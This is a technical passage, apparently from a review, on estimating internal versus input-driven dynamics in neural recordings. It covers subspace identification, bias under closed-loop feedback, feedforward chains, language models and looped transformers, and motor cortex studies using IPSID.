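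Thornhill trusts only the direction in which the eigenvalues move within a session. This works if the error stays constant, which it might not. Suppose one component contains a slow pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.95 and a fast, input-driven pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.5, each with a variance of 1. Regressing the component on its own past gives the average, 0.725. If the population then responds less to input and the variance of the fast pattern drops to 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.80, although neither pattern has become more persistent.

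This is a concern for the click task because Luo and colleagues report that clicks lose their influence once a rat has committed to a choice. Subspace identification can in principle use past activity to tell the two patterns apart, but Thornhill's commitment analysis uses only two delays. To test whether the direction can be trusted, one would simulate a population with a constant A and a weakening response to input, and analyse it with the same eight components and two delays.

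Subspace DMDc worked with two observed variables out of 1,000, while N4SID failed on eight components, but the two results are compatible. Huang and colleagues tested subspace DMDc on nearly linear systems and, in their main test, used 150 delays, which gave the method much more past activity from which to reconstruct the unobserved variables. They also scored the distances between systems, not the eigenvalues. Neither result shows that eigenvalues from a short, reduced recording are accurate.

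The methods can also fail when the full state is available. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (Mai and Clarke, 2026) analysed echo-state networks that helped control simulated walking and swimming bodies. N4SID was so unstable on these networks that some distances between them exceeded one million. Mai and Clarke suspect that the projections produced nearly singular matrices because the networks operated close to chaos.

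The choice of input may have contributed. The input included the agent's previous action and reward, so it wasn't exogenous. The state at each step also already reflected that step's input, so the two predictors in the regression overlapped. Mai and Clarke switched to DMDc and got stable distances. But no one knows the correct distances for these networks, so stability doesn't show that the estimates are right.

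### A correct model that predicts badly

With real recordings, researchers can't compare A with the truth, so they usually judge a model by how well it predicts. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tested whether predictive accuracy can identify the right model, using a simulated zebrafish larva with a body, eyes and a neural circuit that makes it swim along with moving patterns. The circuit's 36 modelled units produced 400,000 samples, one per millisecond, and the task was to predict the next 256 steps.

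The researchers included the circuit's own equations among the candidate models. When the equations received past activity and the retinal signals, their error was as low as the computer's rounding allowed. When the researchers set the retinal signals to zero, the same equations did worse than a baseline that predicted constant activity.

The circuit's first stage shows why. While the fish is at rest, this stage loses 1% of its activity at each step, and the moving pattern keeps replenishing it. Without the retinal signals, the correct model predicts that only 8% of the initial activity is left after 256 steps. In the simulation, the pattern was still moving and the activity was still there, so predicting a constant gave a smaller error. Ranking models by this error would therefore favour dynamics that hardly decay over the correct internal dynamics. *BRAID* (2025), which describes a nonlinear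 method for neural and behavioural data, likewise warns that the effects of ignored inputs can be mistaken for intrinsic dynamics.

Providing the input was necessary but not sufficient. Lueckmann and colleagues also ran an automated search in which a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote and revised the code of candidate models. The best candidate received the sensory signals and had almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods on the kinds of motion in its training data. Its predictions were much worse on a kind of motion it had not been trained on.

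The researchers then calculated how a small change in each unit would affect the others. In the true circuit, units in a later stage receive input from an earlier stage and have no connections among themselves. The model lacked most of this input, and its later units sustained one another instead. Its predictions were very accurate even though it reproduced input-driven activity through recurrence that did not exist in the circuit. Low prediction error on familiar stimuli is therefore poor evidence that a model has separated internally driven from input-driven activity.

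A second search used a wiring diagram that showed which connections exist but not how strong they are. Its best model recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, along with their relative strengths. Its connectivity error was more than 30 times lower, and it performed much better on the new kind of motion. However, the diagram had already ruled out loops in the later stage, so the search didn't have to infer their absence. Researchers have no such diagram of the recorded neurons for most recordings, including those from the rats.

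Lueckmann and colleagues did not test DMDc or N4SID, and their models could observe all 36 units with little noise. In this fish, the swimming signal also changes how quickly activity decays, which a linear model cannot describe because it can only add inputs to the state. During a swimming movement, the first stage loses only 0.2% of its activity per step, which lengthens its time constant from about 100 to 500 milliseconds.

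### Checks for a new analysis

Before interpreting a new recording, researchers should run their complete analysis on simulated data and make at least the following checks. Closed loops and feedforward chains also need their own tests.

- Simulate systems with several known gains, including gains close to the value found in the recording. The closer the gain is to 1, the smaller the acceptable error.
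- Keep A fixed and vary the strength of the input, starting from zero. In a linear system, the estimated eigenvalue should stay the same. In a nonlinear one it may change, so the estimate has to be compared with the network's actual response to a small disturbance at each input strength.
- Simulate two conditions with equal recurrence and unequal input, and compare them in the same way as the real conditions. Any measure that differs between them cannot on its own show a change in internal dynamics. In Thornhill's simulations, the autonomous share failed this check and the eigenvalue passed.
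- Shuffle the trials. Randomly reassigning trials to conditions shows how large a difference arises by chance, and pairing each trial's activity with the input from another trial does the same for the input share. A shuffle doesn't show what caused a difference, however. Two conditions with unequal input can differ by far more than the shuffled data even if their recurrence is equal.
- Repeat these checks after putting the simulated data through the same reduction as the recordings. This means the same number of neurons and trials, realistic spiking noise, and the same bins, smoothing, principal components, delays and window length. N4SID passed on Thornhill's complete echo-state networks, and its eigenvalue failed on eight components of the same networks.

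## When a system produces its own input or works in several stages

In the simulations where N4SID recovered the correct gain, the input did not depend on the system's state. Huang and colleagues also drew the inputs for their four simulated systems independently of the state. But many real inputs depend on what the system has just done. A monkey moving a cursor sees where the cursor goes, which affects its next movement. Frontal cortex sends signals to the thalamus, which sends signals back. A language model reads each token it has just written. In such closed loops, it can be impossible to tell A from B.

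### How feedback hides the internal dynamics

Suppose the input is a fixed linear function of the state, u(t) = K x(t). The state equation then becomes

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B K x(t) + w(t) = (A + BK) x(t) + w(t)

The data determine only the sum A + BK. For any matrix M the same size as B, replacing A with A + MK and B with B − M leaves this sum unchanged, so the new pair fits the data equally well.

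Take a system with one state variable, a gain of 0.6, an input weight of 1 and a feedback of 0.3. Its activity shrinks by a factor of 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.9 per step. Every pair in this table predicts the same data:

| Gain | Input weight | What the pair would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | The true system |
| 0.9 | 0 | The input has no effect |
| 0 | 3 | There are no internal dynamics |
| 1.2 | −1 | Activity would grow without limit if the input did not restrain it |

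The variance shares don't help either. The input is 0.3 times the state, so it predicts the next state as well as the state does, and adding the state to the regression doesn't improve the prediction. The autonomous share is therefore zero whatever the true gain is, while the input share is 0.81. Under Thornhill's rule, this system would count as input-dominated even if the true pair were 0.9 and 0, in which case the input has no influence on the state.

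### What an independent disturbance adds

The ambiguity disappears if something else also changes the input, so that u(t) = 0.3 x(t) + r(t), where r is independent of the state and the noise. An experimenter could add r by moving the monkey's cursor a little at random. The same state then occurs with different inputs, and the differences in the next state show how strongly the input affects it. In the example, regressing the next state on the present state and the input gives the correct coefficients, 0.6 and 1.

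The estimates are more precise when the disturbance r is larger. Suppose the noise in the state has a standard deviation of 1 and the recording has 1,000 steps. If r also has a standard deviation of 1, the standard errors are 0.014 for the gain and 0.03 for the input weight. If r is a tenth as large, they rise to 0.10 and 0.32. A small disturbance is enough in principle, but it may require a very long recording.

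### Why N4SID remains biased

The regression works in this example because the noise w(t) arrives after the input u(t) and cannot have influenced it. N4SID also predicts several steps ahead, using the inputs that arrive in the meantime. For two steps, the true relation is

x(t+2) = 0.36 x(t) + 0.6 u(t) + u(t+1) + [0.6 w(t) + w(t+1)]

The noise w(t) changes the state before u(t+1) arrives, and through the feedback it also changes u(t+1). The regression therefore attributes part of the noise's effect to u(t+1). If r and w have the same variance, the estimated weight of u(t+1) is 1.17 instead of 1, and the weight of x(t) is 0.33 instead of 0.36. Dividing 0.33 by the one-step weight of 0.6, as in the simple two-step method described earlier, gives a gain of 0.55.

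The error grows as the disturbance gets smaller. If r has a tenth of the variance of w, the estimated gain is 0.32. As r vanishes, the estimated gain approaches 0 and the weight of u(t+1) approaches 3, which is one of the wrong pairs in the table. A longer recording would not correct any of these errors.

*Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* gives the same explanation for all standard subspace methods. Feedback makes the future inputs correlated with the noise, so N4SID and related methods give biased estimates.

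Ordinary regression does better than N4SID here only because the example has no measurement noise and the whole state is observed, neither of which is true of neural recordings.

### Methods for closed loops

Control engineers have worked on this problem for decades. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) dealt with identifiability and accuracy under feedback. Engineers often can't avoid feedback, because an unstable machine may be dangerous without its controller, and testing a factory without feedback may spoil its products.

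Many of the newer methods rely on the fact that one-step predictions remain unbiased. Ljung and McKelvey proposed such a method in *Subspace identification from closed loop data* (1996). According to Jansson's *A New Subspace Identification Method for Open and Closed Loop Data* (2005), they first fit a high-order ARX model, which predicts the next measurement from many past measurements and inputs. They then use this model to predict further ahead, and estimate the state from those predictions. In the example above, this means estimating 0.6 from one step and calculating 0.6² = 0.36 for two steps, instead of estimating the two-step weight in a separate regression.

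The innovation estimation method solves the same problem differently. It treats the one-step prediction errors as estimates of the noise and includes them as predictors when it predicts further ahead. This separates the effect of the noise from that of the input in the regression. A third method, SSARX, uses the one-step model to subtract the effects of future inputs and outputs before it estimates the state. All three methods need enough past steps to capture the state, but each additional step makes the estimates less precise.

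*Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* lists three conditions for using such methods:

- An outside signal, uncorrelated with the noise, must disturb the loop and be persistently exciting.
- The loop must contain a delay of at least one time step.
- The system must be stable while the feedback is operating.

These methods need an outside signal to exist, but they don't require a recording of it, only of the total input and the output. *Bridging the Prediction Error Method and Subspace Identification* (2025) similarly assumes that the input consists of feedback plus an external signal, and that the loop is stable. In *A Simple Subspace Identification Method of Closed-Loop Systems Using Orthogonal Decomposition*, Katayama, Tanaka and Enomoto identify both the system and its controller, but they also require the system to be stable without feedback.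 That would exclude the earlier example from Proctor and colleagues, where a controller restrains a variable with an eigenvalue of 1.5.

Jansson compared the methods on a simulated system whose controller subtracted the latest output from a random external signal, in 50 runs of 3,000 samples each. CCA, a standard subspace method, did worse than it had without feedback, although its estimates were still reasonable. SSARX and Jansson's new method gave nearly identical results, while Ljung and McKelvey's method had larger bias and variance.

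*Nuclear Norm Subspace Identification (N2SID) for short data batches* (2014) includes a second test, in which feedback changes the persistence of the loop. The simulated system has eigenvalues of 0 and 0.7, but the controller moves all the closed-loop eigenvalues to 0.5. An analysis that ignored the input would therefore find 0.5 instead of the correct dominant eigenvalue, 0.7. N2SID fitted better than N4SID in 59 of 100 runs, and its eigenvalue estimates varied less from run to run, though less variation doesn't necessarily mean less bias. *Closed-Loop Consistent, Causal Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2025) still describes closed-loop data as an active research problem in a related area of control.

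The delay condition could be hard to meet in the brain. If a signal travels from cortex to thalamus and back in 15 milliseconds, the whole loop fits inside a 25-millisecond bin. The activity and the input in that bin then affect each other, and no regression on these bins can separate the two effects. Shorter bins would help, but they contain fewer spikes. The outside signal is also a problem, because an experimenter can disturb a cursor but usually can't control what else reaches the thalamus.

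### Simulations with fed-back input

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* tests the standard methods on simulated systems whose input depends on the state. When this dependence was strong, both N4SID and plain DMD could give badly wrong eigenvalues, including values above 1.

The pair 1.2 and −1 in the table above shows how an eigenvalue above 1 can arise. The fit assigns too much growth to the system, and the input term cancels it. Such a value is therefore a useful warning sign, but it isn't always an error, since feedback can stabilise a system that really is unstable. An estimate below 1 may be just as wrong, and the error is harder to notice.

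The autonomous share was more reliable. At moderate coupling between state and input, Thornhill could still detect a real difference in recurrence by comparing the share with shuffled trials. At the strongest coupling, the systems' autonomous shares no longer followed the order of their true gains.

A formula for one state variable shows how this can happen. With an input weight of 1 and u(t) = k x(t) + r(t),

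autonomous share = a² · Var(r) / [k² Var(x) + Var(r)]

where a is the true gain. A higher gain raises a², but it also raises the variance of the state, and more of the input then comes from feedback. If r and the noise in the state both have a variance of 1, the shares are:

| True gain | No feedback | Feedback of 0.1 | Feedback of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
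| 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

With weak feedback, the shares are almost correct. With a feedback of 0.3, the system with the highest gain gets the lowest share. Its gain and the feedback add up to 0.99, which makes the state so variable that almost all of the input is a copy of it. The coupling at which this happens depends on the size of the independent disturbance, so a coupling that is moderate in one system may be strong in another. Anyone who uses the shares in a closed loop should measure how well the state predicts the input and simulate that degree of coupling.

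### A language model that reads its own text

When a language model writes, each token it produces becomes its next input. In the linear model, x(t) is the state that produces a token, u(t) is the embedding of that token, and x(t+1) is the state after the language model has read it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can solve problems it otherwise couldn't if it writes intermediate tokens and reads them back before answering, and that the gain depends on how many tokens it writes. One example is simulating a finite-state machine, which must track its current state as it reads. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that such proofs typically use the generated tokens to store the machine's state between steps. The text can therefore work as a memory, although a model may also write tokens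 that its later computation ignores (*Understanding LLM Failures*, 2026).

*Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) describes the cycle as a hidden state that produces a token, which then produces the next hidden state. If nothing else passed from one step to the next, the true A would be zero and all the persistence would come from BK, the path through the text. The model could then keep an answer for hundreds of tokens without any internal dynamics in the sense of A. Attention complicates this because the model also reads its earlier hidden states, but the earlier text determines these states.

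To find out how long the model and its text together preserve a decision, a researcher needs only A + BK, and can estimate it without separating the two terms. Finding out how much of the next hidden state is due to the new token does require separating them, which takes variation in the tokens that doesn't come from the state.

Random sampling provides one. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, the software in effect tosses a coin, and the result is independent of everything the model has computed so far. The embedding of the chosen token equals the probability-weighted average embedding plus a random deviation, which serves as r.

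The amount of randomness depends on how certain the model is. If the two possible tokens are coded as +1 and −1, the random part has a variance of 1 when each token has a probability of 50%. When one token has a probability of 99%, the variance is 0.04, and the standard error of B is about five times larger for the same number of tokens. B is therefore hard to estimate from predictable text. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the probabilities more equal, would add randomness, but the model would then write less typical text.

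Unlike brain recordings, a language model provides the probabilities of its possible next tokens at every step. A researcher can therefore calculate the random part, r, exactly by subtracting the probability-weighted average embedding from the embedding of the chosen token. Regressing the next state on r alone estimates B without interference from the correlation between state and token.

In deterministic decoding, the software always chooses the most probable token, so the prompt determines the whole text, and running the same prompt again produces the same data. Each generated token is then a function of the model's own state.

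A linear regression may still return a unique answer in this case because choosing the most probable token is a nonlinear operation, but that answer depends entirely on the nonlinearity. Suppose a model's state is a single number, its token is +1 if the state is positive and −1 if it is negative, and its internal dynamics also move every positive state to +1 and every negative state to −1. The token then equals the next state. A regression would attribute the next state entirely to the token (A = 0, B = 1), although the token had no influence on it.

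Reducing the state to a few components creates a similar problem. The token depends on the whole hidden state, so it can vary even when the eight retained components stay the same. This variation is not an independent disturbance if the omitted components also influence the next state. The regression would then attribute their effect to the token.

The alternative is an exogenous input, a text that the model did not write and can't influence. This helps only if the text differs from what the model would have written, because feeding a saved text back into the model that generated it would give the same hidden states and therefore the same regression. Text by a human author does differ, but the model can predict many of its words, and where it can, the state and the next token are still correlated. Random words would remove most of this correlation, but they would also put the model in states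 that rarely occur when it reads normal text.

*Understanding LLM Failures* suggests intervening on the written reasoning and measuring how the final answer changes. Replacing individual tokens in that reasoning could also provide the random disturbance for estimating B, if the researcher chose the positions and content of the replacements independently of the hidden states. Thornhill's measurements on generated tokens use the standard N4SID estimator in a closed loop, and its eigenvalues were unreliable in the closed-loop simulations.

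### Feedforward chains

A feedforward chain causes a different problem. Its input can be exogenous and its wiring has no loops, but an analysis may still find persistence. For a chain of three stages, the internal operator is

A = [0 0 0; 1 0 0; 0 1 0]

It moves activity one stage along at each step, and all its eigenvalues are zero, as in the ten-stage chain described earlier.

These zeros are extremely sensitive to errors. Suppose the estimate for a chain of K stages contains a small error e in the upper right corner, as if the last stage fed weakly into the first. Activity that goes around this false loop needs K steps and returns multiplied by e. An eigenvalue λ must therefore satisfy λᴷ = e, which gives a magnitude of

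|λ| = e^(1/K)

With eight stages, an error of 0.001 gives an eigenvalue of 0.42, and an error of 0.004 gives 0.50. In a one-stage system, an error of 0.001 would move the eigenvalue only from 0 to 0.001.

Thornhill found this effect in simulation. The estimated dominant eigenvalue was about 0.5 for a chain, and for a recurrent network it matched the true value of 0.90. Between the first and second halves of the simulation, the chain's eigenvalue changed by more than the median rise of 0.016 that Thornhill reports after commitment in the rats, while the recurrent network's stayed the same. Comparing the two halves of a recording is therefore a simple way to look for this kind of error, although a stable value doesn't rule out a chain.

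The estimated dominant eigenvalue can be nonzero even for a system without memory. Thornhill simulated a static map, in which the next state depends only on the present input, so A is zero. The estimated autonomous share was correctly zero, but the estimated dominant eigenvalue was 0.27. The fit used eight dimensions, although the system had no dynamics to describe. Random errors of about 0.1 in every entry of an eight-by-eight matrix typically produce a largest eigenvalue near 0.1 × √8 = 0.28, and a simple regression on 100 independent data points has errors of roughly this size.

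The variance shares identify the static map but can't distinguish a chain from a loop. In a ten-stage chain with white input, the present state exactly predicts nine of the ten stages at the next step, and the input determines the other. If all stages have equal variance, the autonomous share is 0.90. A single unit that feeds back onto itself with a gain of 0.95 also has an autonomous share of 0.90.

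Even an eigenvalue as high as the 0.90 estimated in the rats would not exclude a chain if the analysis reduces the recording to a few components. Suppose one component is the sum of the activity in all ten stages. At each step, nine of the ten signals in this sum remain and one is replaced, so regressing the sum on its previous value gives a coefficient of 0.90. Subspace identification could in principle recover the ten stages from enough past steps, but the commitment analysis used two delays, which are too few.

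The difference appears over longer intervals. In the chain, sums ten steps apart share no signals, so their correlation is zero. In a loop with a gain of 0.90, activity ten steps apart still has a correlation of 0.35. An analysis should therefore check how activity fades over many steps. This is easiest when the input is white or has stopped, because a slow input can also keep the correlation high.

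### Memory without feedback

A chain whose eigenvalues are all zero can still be a useful memory, because it keeps a trace of an input for as many steps as it has stages. Thornhill cites two papers for this point, *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (Goldman, 2009) and *Memory traces in dynamical systems* (Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky, 2008). With 40 stages and 25 milliseconds per stage, the trace would last one second, which is longer than many decisions take in laboratory experiments.

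The anatomy doesn't settle the matter, because a network with loops in its wiring can behave like a chain. Take one excitatory neuron and one inhibitory neuron, each connected with equal strength to itself and to the other:

A = [1 −1; 1 −1]

The network has every possible connection, but applying A twice gives zero. If the excitatory neuron is more active than the inhibitory one, both neurons receive the difference at the next step. Their activity is then equal, so excitation and inhibition cancel, and both neurons are silent at the step after that. Although the network is recurrent, it behaves like a two-stage chain in which the difference between the neurons' activity drives their sum, and the sum has no further effect. Larger networks can contain longer hidden chains and preserve a signal for correspondingly longer.

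Lasting activity in cortex may come from one pattern that decays slowly or from a series of patterns that pass the signal along. Thornhill's method can't distinguish between the two. The preprint cites a review by Khona and Fiete (2022) for the limit of the second explanation. Activity that continues indefinitely after the input ends requires recurrence, because any finite series of stages eventually runs out. But decisions last for a limited time, and recordings made during a decision may be too short to reveal this limit.

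The layers of an ordinary transformer form a chain by construction, which is why Thornhill bases no claim on eigenvalues estimated across them.

### Transformers that repeat a block

Looped transformers are recurrent across their depth because they apply the same block of layers repeatedly, rather than passing a hidden state through a stack of different layers. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes this as the counterpart of recurrence through generated tokens. There, the model applies one shared block L times for each token it writes, which moves part of the computation from the text into the hidden states.

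The linear equation suits these models better than it suits ordinary transformers, because every step uses the same weights. If t counts the loops, a single A can describe the dynamics near a given state, and the dominant eigenvalue of A determines how quickly a small disturbance fades per loop. As with ordinary transformers, the state should include every token position.

The input is harder to handle. In some designs the model receives the embeddings only once, as its starting state. There is then no input during the loops and no B to estimate. In others, the model adds the same embeddings again at every loop. This input is exogenous as long as the text is fixed, but it never changes while the block repeats:

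x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u

A single run can reveal at most the product Bu, a constant vector added at every loop. If the input has eight components, infinitely many matrices B produce the same vector. The recovered vector also includes any constant term in the block itself.

Running many different prompts changes u between runs, but this helps less if the states settle quickly. Let the gain be 0.6, the input weight 1 and the input 1. Starting from zero, the state goes through 1, 1.6 and 1.96 and approaches 2.5. Once it has arrived, every pair that satisfies

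2.5 a + b = 2.5

fits the data. The true pair of 0.6 and 1 does, but so do 0 and 2.5, which would mean that the model has no internal dynamics, and 1 and 0, which would mean that it never forgets anything and ignores its input. Other prompts lead to other resting states, but each of these is again 2.5 times its input, so they add no new information. Only the loops before the state has settled can separate A from B.

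The variance shares for the same model then depend on how the researcher combines the runs. During a single run, the input is constant and explains no variance, so the autonomous share is 1. If the researcher instead compares settled states across many prompts, the input explains all the variance and the autonomous share is 0.

A researcher who only needs A can remove the constant input by subtracting each state from the one after it:

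x(t+2) − x(t+1) = A [x(t+1) − x(t)]

In the example, the differences are 1, 0.6 and 0.36, each 0.6 times the one before. With many state variables, a few loops provide too few differences to estimate the matrix A. Pooling prompts provides more, but it assumes that the same A applies to all of them, and A can differ between resting states because the block is nonlinear.

Estimating B requires an input that changes during the loops. The researcher can add a small random vector to the input at every loop and record how the next state responds. Vectors that are independent of the state meet the condition for an exogenous input, and they also keep the state from settling completely.

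## Results on movement-related brain activity

Motor cortex controls voluntary arm movements by sending patterns of activity towards the spinal cord. Neuroscientists disagree about where these patterns come from. Motor cortex might generate the whole pattern for a reach by itself once the reach has begun, much as spinal circuits generate the rhythm of walking. Or it might need signals from other brain areas throughout the movement.

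*Computation through neural population dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) describes the rate of change of a neural population's state x as f(x, u), where u is the input. Researchers agree that motor cortex receives input, but disagree about whether the input still matters while the arm is moving or only sets the state from which the movement starts.

### Rotation during a reach

Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, found a brief but strong oscillation in the motor cortex of reaching monkeys, although a reach is not a rhythmic movement. The size and phase of the oscillation followed from the state of the population before the movement began. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, a critique of this work, gives the underlying model as dX/dt = MX, where every entry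 of M is the negative of its mirror image. With two components, this is

dx₁/dt = −ω x₂

dx₂/dt = ω x₁

The change is always at a right angle to the state, so the state moves in a circle. Over one time step, the eigenvalues have a magnitude of exactly 1, so the rotation never fades. The model has no input term, so the preparatory state, which sets the size of the circle and the starting point on it, determines the activity during the rest of the reach.

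If this model fits well, does motor cortex generate the rotation? Kalidindi and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, applied the same analysis to area 2, a part of the cortex that processes sensation from the limbs, and to the arm movements themselves:

| Data | Frequency in the two monkeys | R², rotation only | R², any linear model |
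|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | 1.0 and 1.7 Hz | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Arm movement | 1.3 and 1.2 Hz | 0.39 | 0.51 |

These reaches lasted about 400 milliseconds, so the activity in area 2 completed only 0.4 to 0.7 of a turn. Any two signals that rise and fall one after the other trace an arc like this. When a hand moves to a target, for example, its speed rises before its position has changed much. The rotation in the arm data can't be evidence that the arm generates its own movements, so the same fit isn't evidence that cortex generates its own activity. Kalidindi and colleagues argue that a feedback controller, which keeps correcting the movement using signals from the limb, would also be expected to produce rotations. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* proposes that waves of activity crossing the cortex produce the rotations.

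### Interrupting the input

A more direct way to test the dispute is to interfere with the activity. In *Cortical pattern generation during dexterous movement is input-driven*, Sauerbrei, Guo and colleagues (2019) did this with optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, in mice that reached for and grasped a target.

Sauerbrei and colleagues pushed motor cortex into an abnormal state, which prevented the mice from starting to reach. After the perturbation ended, the cortex either immediately produced the normal reaching pattern, without passing through the normal initial state, or failed to produce the pattern at all. This is hard to reconcile with an account in which the preparatory state determines everything that follows. The researchers concluded that the two outcomes probably differed because of external input, but unrecorded neurons within motor cortex could also have differed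 between trials.

They then inactivated the thalamus, which relays much of the input to motor cortex. Inactivation at the start of a trial prevented the movement, and inactivation at any later stage stopped the hand from progressing to the target. Inactivation also disturbed activity in motor cortex. When they recorded both areas at once, the current state of cortex and the activity in the thalamus each helped to predict how cortical activity would change, which means that both A and B matter in the linear model.

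The inactivation shows that motor cortex needs the thalamus, but not that the thalamus supplies the pattern. Cortical neurons might need a constant background input to remain responsive to one another, in which case removing it would stop even a pattern that the cortex generates itself. The recordings help distinguish these possibilities, because a constant input couldn't predict changes in activity. World Wide's *Neural Population Dynamics for Skilled Motor Control*, a seminar abstract about experiments of this kind in mice, describes the thalamic input as time-varying. But the thalamus also receives signals from motor cortex, so some of its activity may reflect what the cortex has just done. Sauerbrei and colleagues conclude that the pattern generator is distributed across several strongly interacting areas, which seems a better description than either "autonomous" or "driven".

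Some inputs to motor cortex matter less than others. In *Disrupting cortico-cerebellar communication impairs dexterity*, Guo, Sauerbrei and colleagues (2021) stimulated the pontine nuclei of mice to disrupt the signals these nuclei relay between cortex and cerebellum. The mice usually still started to reach, but their reaches were less precise or less successful, and their cortical activity remained largely normal.

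The evidence for autonomous rotation comes mostly from monkeys, and the evidence from inactivation comes from mice, so a difference between species could explain some of the disagreement. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* compares ballistic with sustained trials in people who used a brain-machine interface. The distance between neural activity in the two conditions was small at first and grew later. This suggests input during the movement, because activity that started out the same should have stayed the same if the initial state determined the movement. About 5% of neurons differed significantly between conditions for a given target, and more than 40% did for at least one target. These percentages are weak evidence on their own, because with a significance threshold of 0.05 and no correction for multiple tests, chance alone would produce 5% for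 one target and 34% for at least one of eight.

The population distance is more convincing because it is cross-validated, so noise does not inflate it on average. But an autonomous system could still produce a growing distance if the initial states differed slightly in a direction the electrodes did not detect.

### How IPSID uses behaviour

Vahidi and colleagues approach the question without interfering with the brain. Their method, IPSID (input preferential subspace identification), adds an equation for behaviour to the linear model:

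z(t) = C_z x(t) + D_z u(t) + ε(t)

Here z is the behaviour, such as the position and velocity of a cursor. The state x has two parts, one that contributes to behaviour and one that describes the remaining neural activity. This division is useful because the activity related to a particular movement is often a small part of the total. If a pattern unrelated to the movement accounts for ten times as much variance as the movement pattern, a standard subspace method limited to one pattern will usually recover the unrelated one.

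Vahidi and colleagues avoid this by extracting the state in stages:

1. They predict future behaviour from past neural activity and past input, using the same kind of oblique projection that N4SID uses for future neural activity. As in N4SID, the projection removes the effect of future inputs. The result gives the behaviour-relevant part of the state.
2. They subtract the neural activity that this part explains, and apply another oblique projection to what remains. This gives the other part of the state. A researcher interested only in behaviour can skip this step.
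3. They estimate A, B and the other matrices by least squares from the extracted states.

A target on a screen can also affect behaviour through brain areas that the electrodes don't record. In that case, the first step could find dynamics that are not in the recording. An optional preliminary step therefore replaces the measured behaviour with the part that neural activity can account for. Once IPSID has fitted the model, estimating the state in new data requires only neural activity and input.

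Vahidi and colleagues compared IPSID, which uses both the input and behaviour, with three other methods to see what each kind of data contributes. PSID ignores the input, INDM ignores behaviour, and NDM ignores both. In a simulation with four state variables, two of them relevant to behaviour, IPSID's normalised eigenvalue error was 0.0008, compared with 0.75 to 1.1 for the other methods. A value of 1 means that the average error is as large as the eigenvalues.

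In 100 random systems with six state variables, two of them again relevant, IPSID recovered the relevant eigenvalues using only two state variables. INDM, which doesn't use behaviour, needed all six, and therefore far more data, because larger models are harder to estimate. The methods without an input remained inaccurate even with eight variables, so a larger model didn't make up for the missing input.

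The most realistic simulation used a brain model that moved a cursor to targets in three tasks. The targets followed one another around a circle, alternated between the centre and the edge, or appeared at random places on a grid. The internal dynamics were the same in all three tasks, but only IPSID found the same eigenvalues each time. In the circle task, PSID and NDM found a rhythm close to 0.2 Hz, the frequency at which the targets went around the circle.

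### Three monkeys and two tasks

Vahidi and colleagues then analysed existing recordings from three monkeys. Monkeys I and L used a fingertip to move a cursor to random targets on a grid, while electrodes recorded from primary motor cortex. Monkey T held a handle and made sequences of reaches to random targets, while electrodes recorded from dorsal premotor cortex, an area involved in preparing movements. The input was the position of the current target.

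In a linear model, a constant target sets the point where the state comes to rest. A new target moves this point, and the internal dynamics determine how the state gets there. Without the target as an input, PSID again found eigenvalues close to those of the target sequence.

The most common eigenvalues correspond to these frequencies and decay times:

| Monkey | Behaviour-relevant dynamics (IPSID) | Overall dynamics (INDM) |
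|---|---|---|
| I | 0.54 Hz, 0.54 s | 0.03 Hz, 1.16 s and 0.55 Hz, 1.6 s |
| L | 0.45 Hz, 0.54 s | 0.03 Hz, 1.4 s and 0.43 Hz, 0.64 s |
| T | 0.57 Hz, 0.52 s | 0.12 Hz, 0.97 s and 1.2 Hz, 1.3 s |

By three statistical measures, the behaviour-relevant dynamics were much more similar across the three monkeys than the overall dynamics were. Vahidi and colleagues suggest that motor cortex may perform similar computations in both tasks.

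The behaviour-relevant pattern also decays quickly relative to its rotation. One cycle at 0.54 Hz lasts 1.85 seconds, more than three decay times, so almost nothing would remain by the end of it. The pure rotation model has no decay.

IPSID predicted the cursor's movement from neural activity better than INDM and NDM did, and predicted neural activity better than PSID did. In monkeys I and T, these differences had p-values below 0.0005. The p-values are weaker evidence than they look, because the 70 cross-validation folds for monkey I came from only seven sessions and are not independent. But the differences were in the same direction in all three animals, and IPSID still predicted neural activity better than PSID when the prediction left out the direct effect of the target on neural activity.

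The similarity needs careful interpretation because the overall dynamics of monkeys I and L are also similar in frequency, and most of the contrast comes from monkey T. Monkey T differed from the others in task, recorded area and laboratory, so three animals are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

The behaviour might also produce the similarity. IPSID selects the neural patterns that best predict the cursor's position and velocity. All three monkeys made arm movements in a plane, and their arms presumably move in similar ways. If neural activity follows the arm, the selected patterns will have the arm's dynamics, whatever computation the cortex performs. Fitting a linear model to the cursor and target data, without neural recordings, would be a useful control. If that model also gave about 0.5 Hz and half a second, the result would be little evidence about cortex in particular.

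The target may also not be independent of motor cortex activity. In the grid task, the targets followed one another without a gap. If each new target appeared only after the monkey reached the last one, the timing of the input depended on the movement, and therefore on motor cortex activity. Such feedback can bias subspace estimates.

### BRAID and the cost of a linear fit

*BRAID* is a nonlinear successor to IPSID by the same group. It replaces the matrices with small neural networks, any of which the researcher can keep linear. Like IPSID, it first learns the dynamics relevant to behaviour and then, optionally, the rest. It still adds the input's effect to the internal dynamics, so an input has the same immediate effect on the state whatever that state is.

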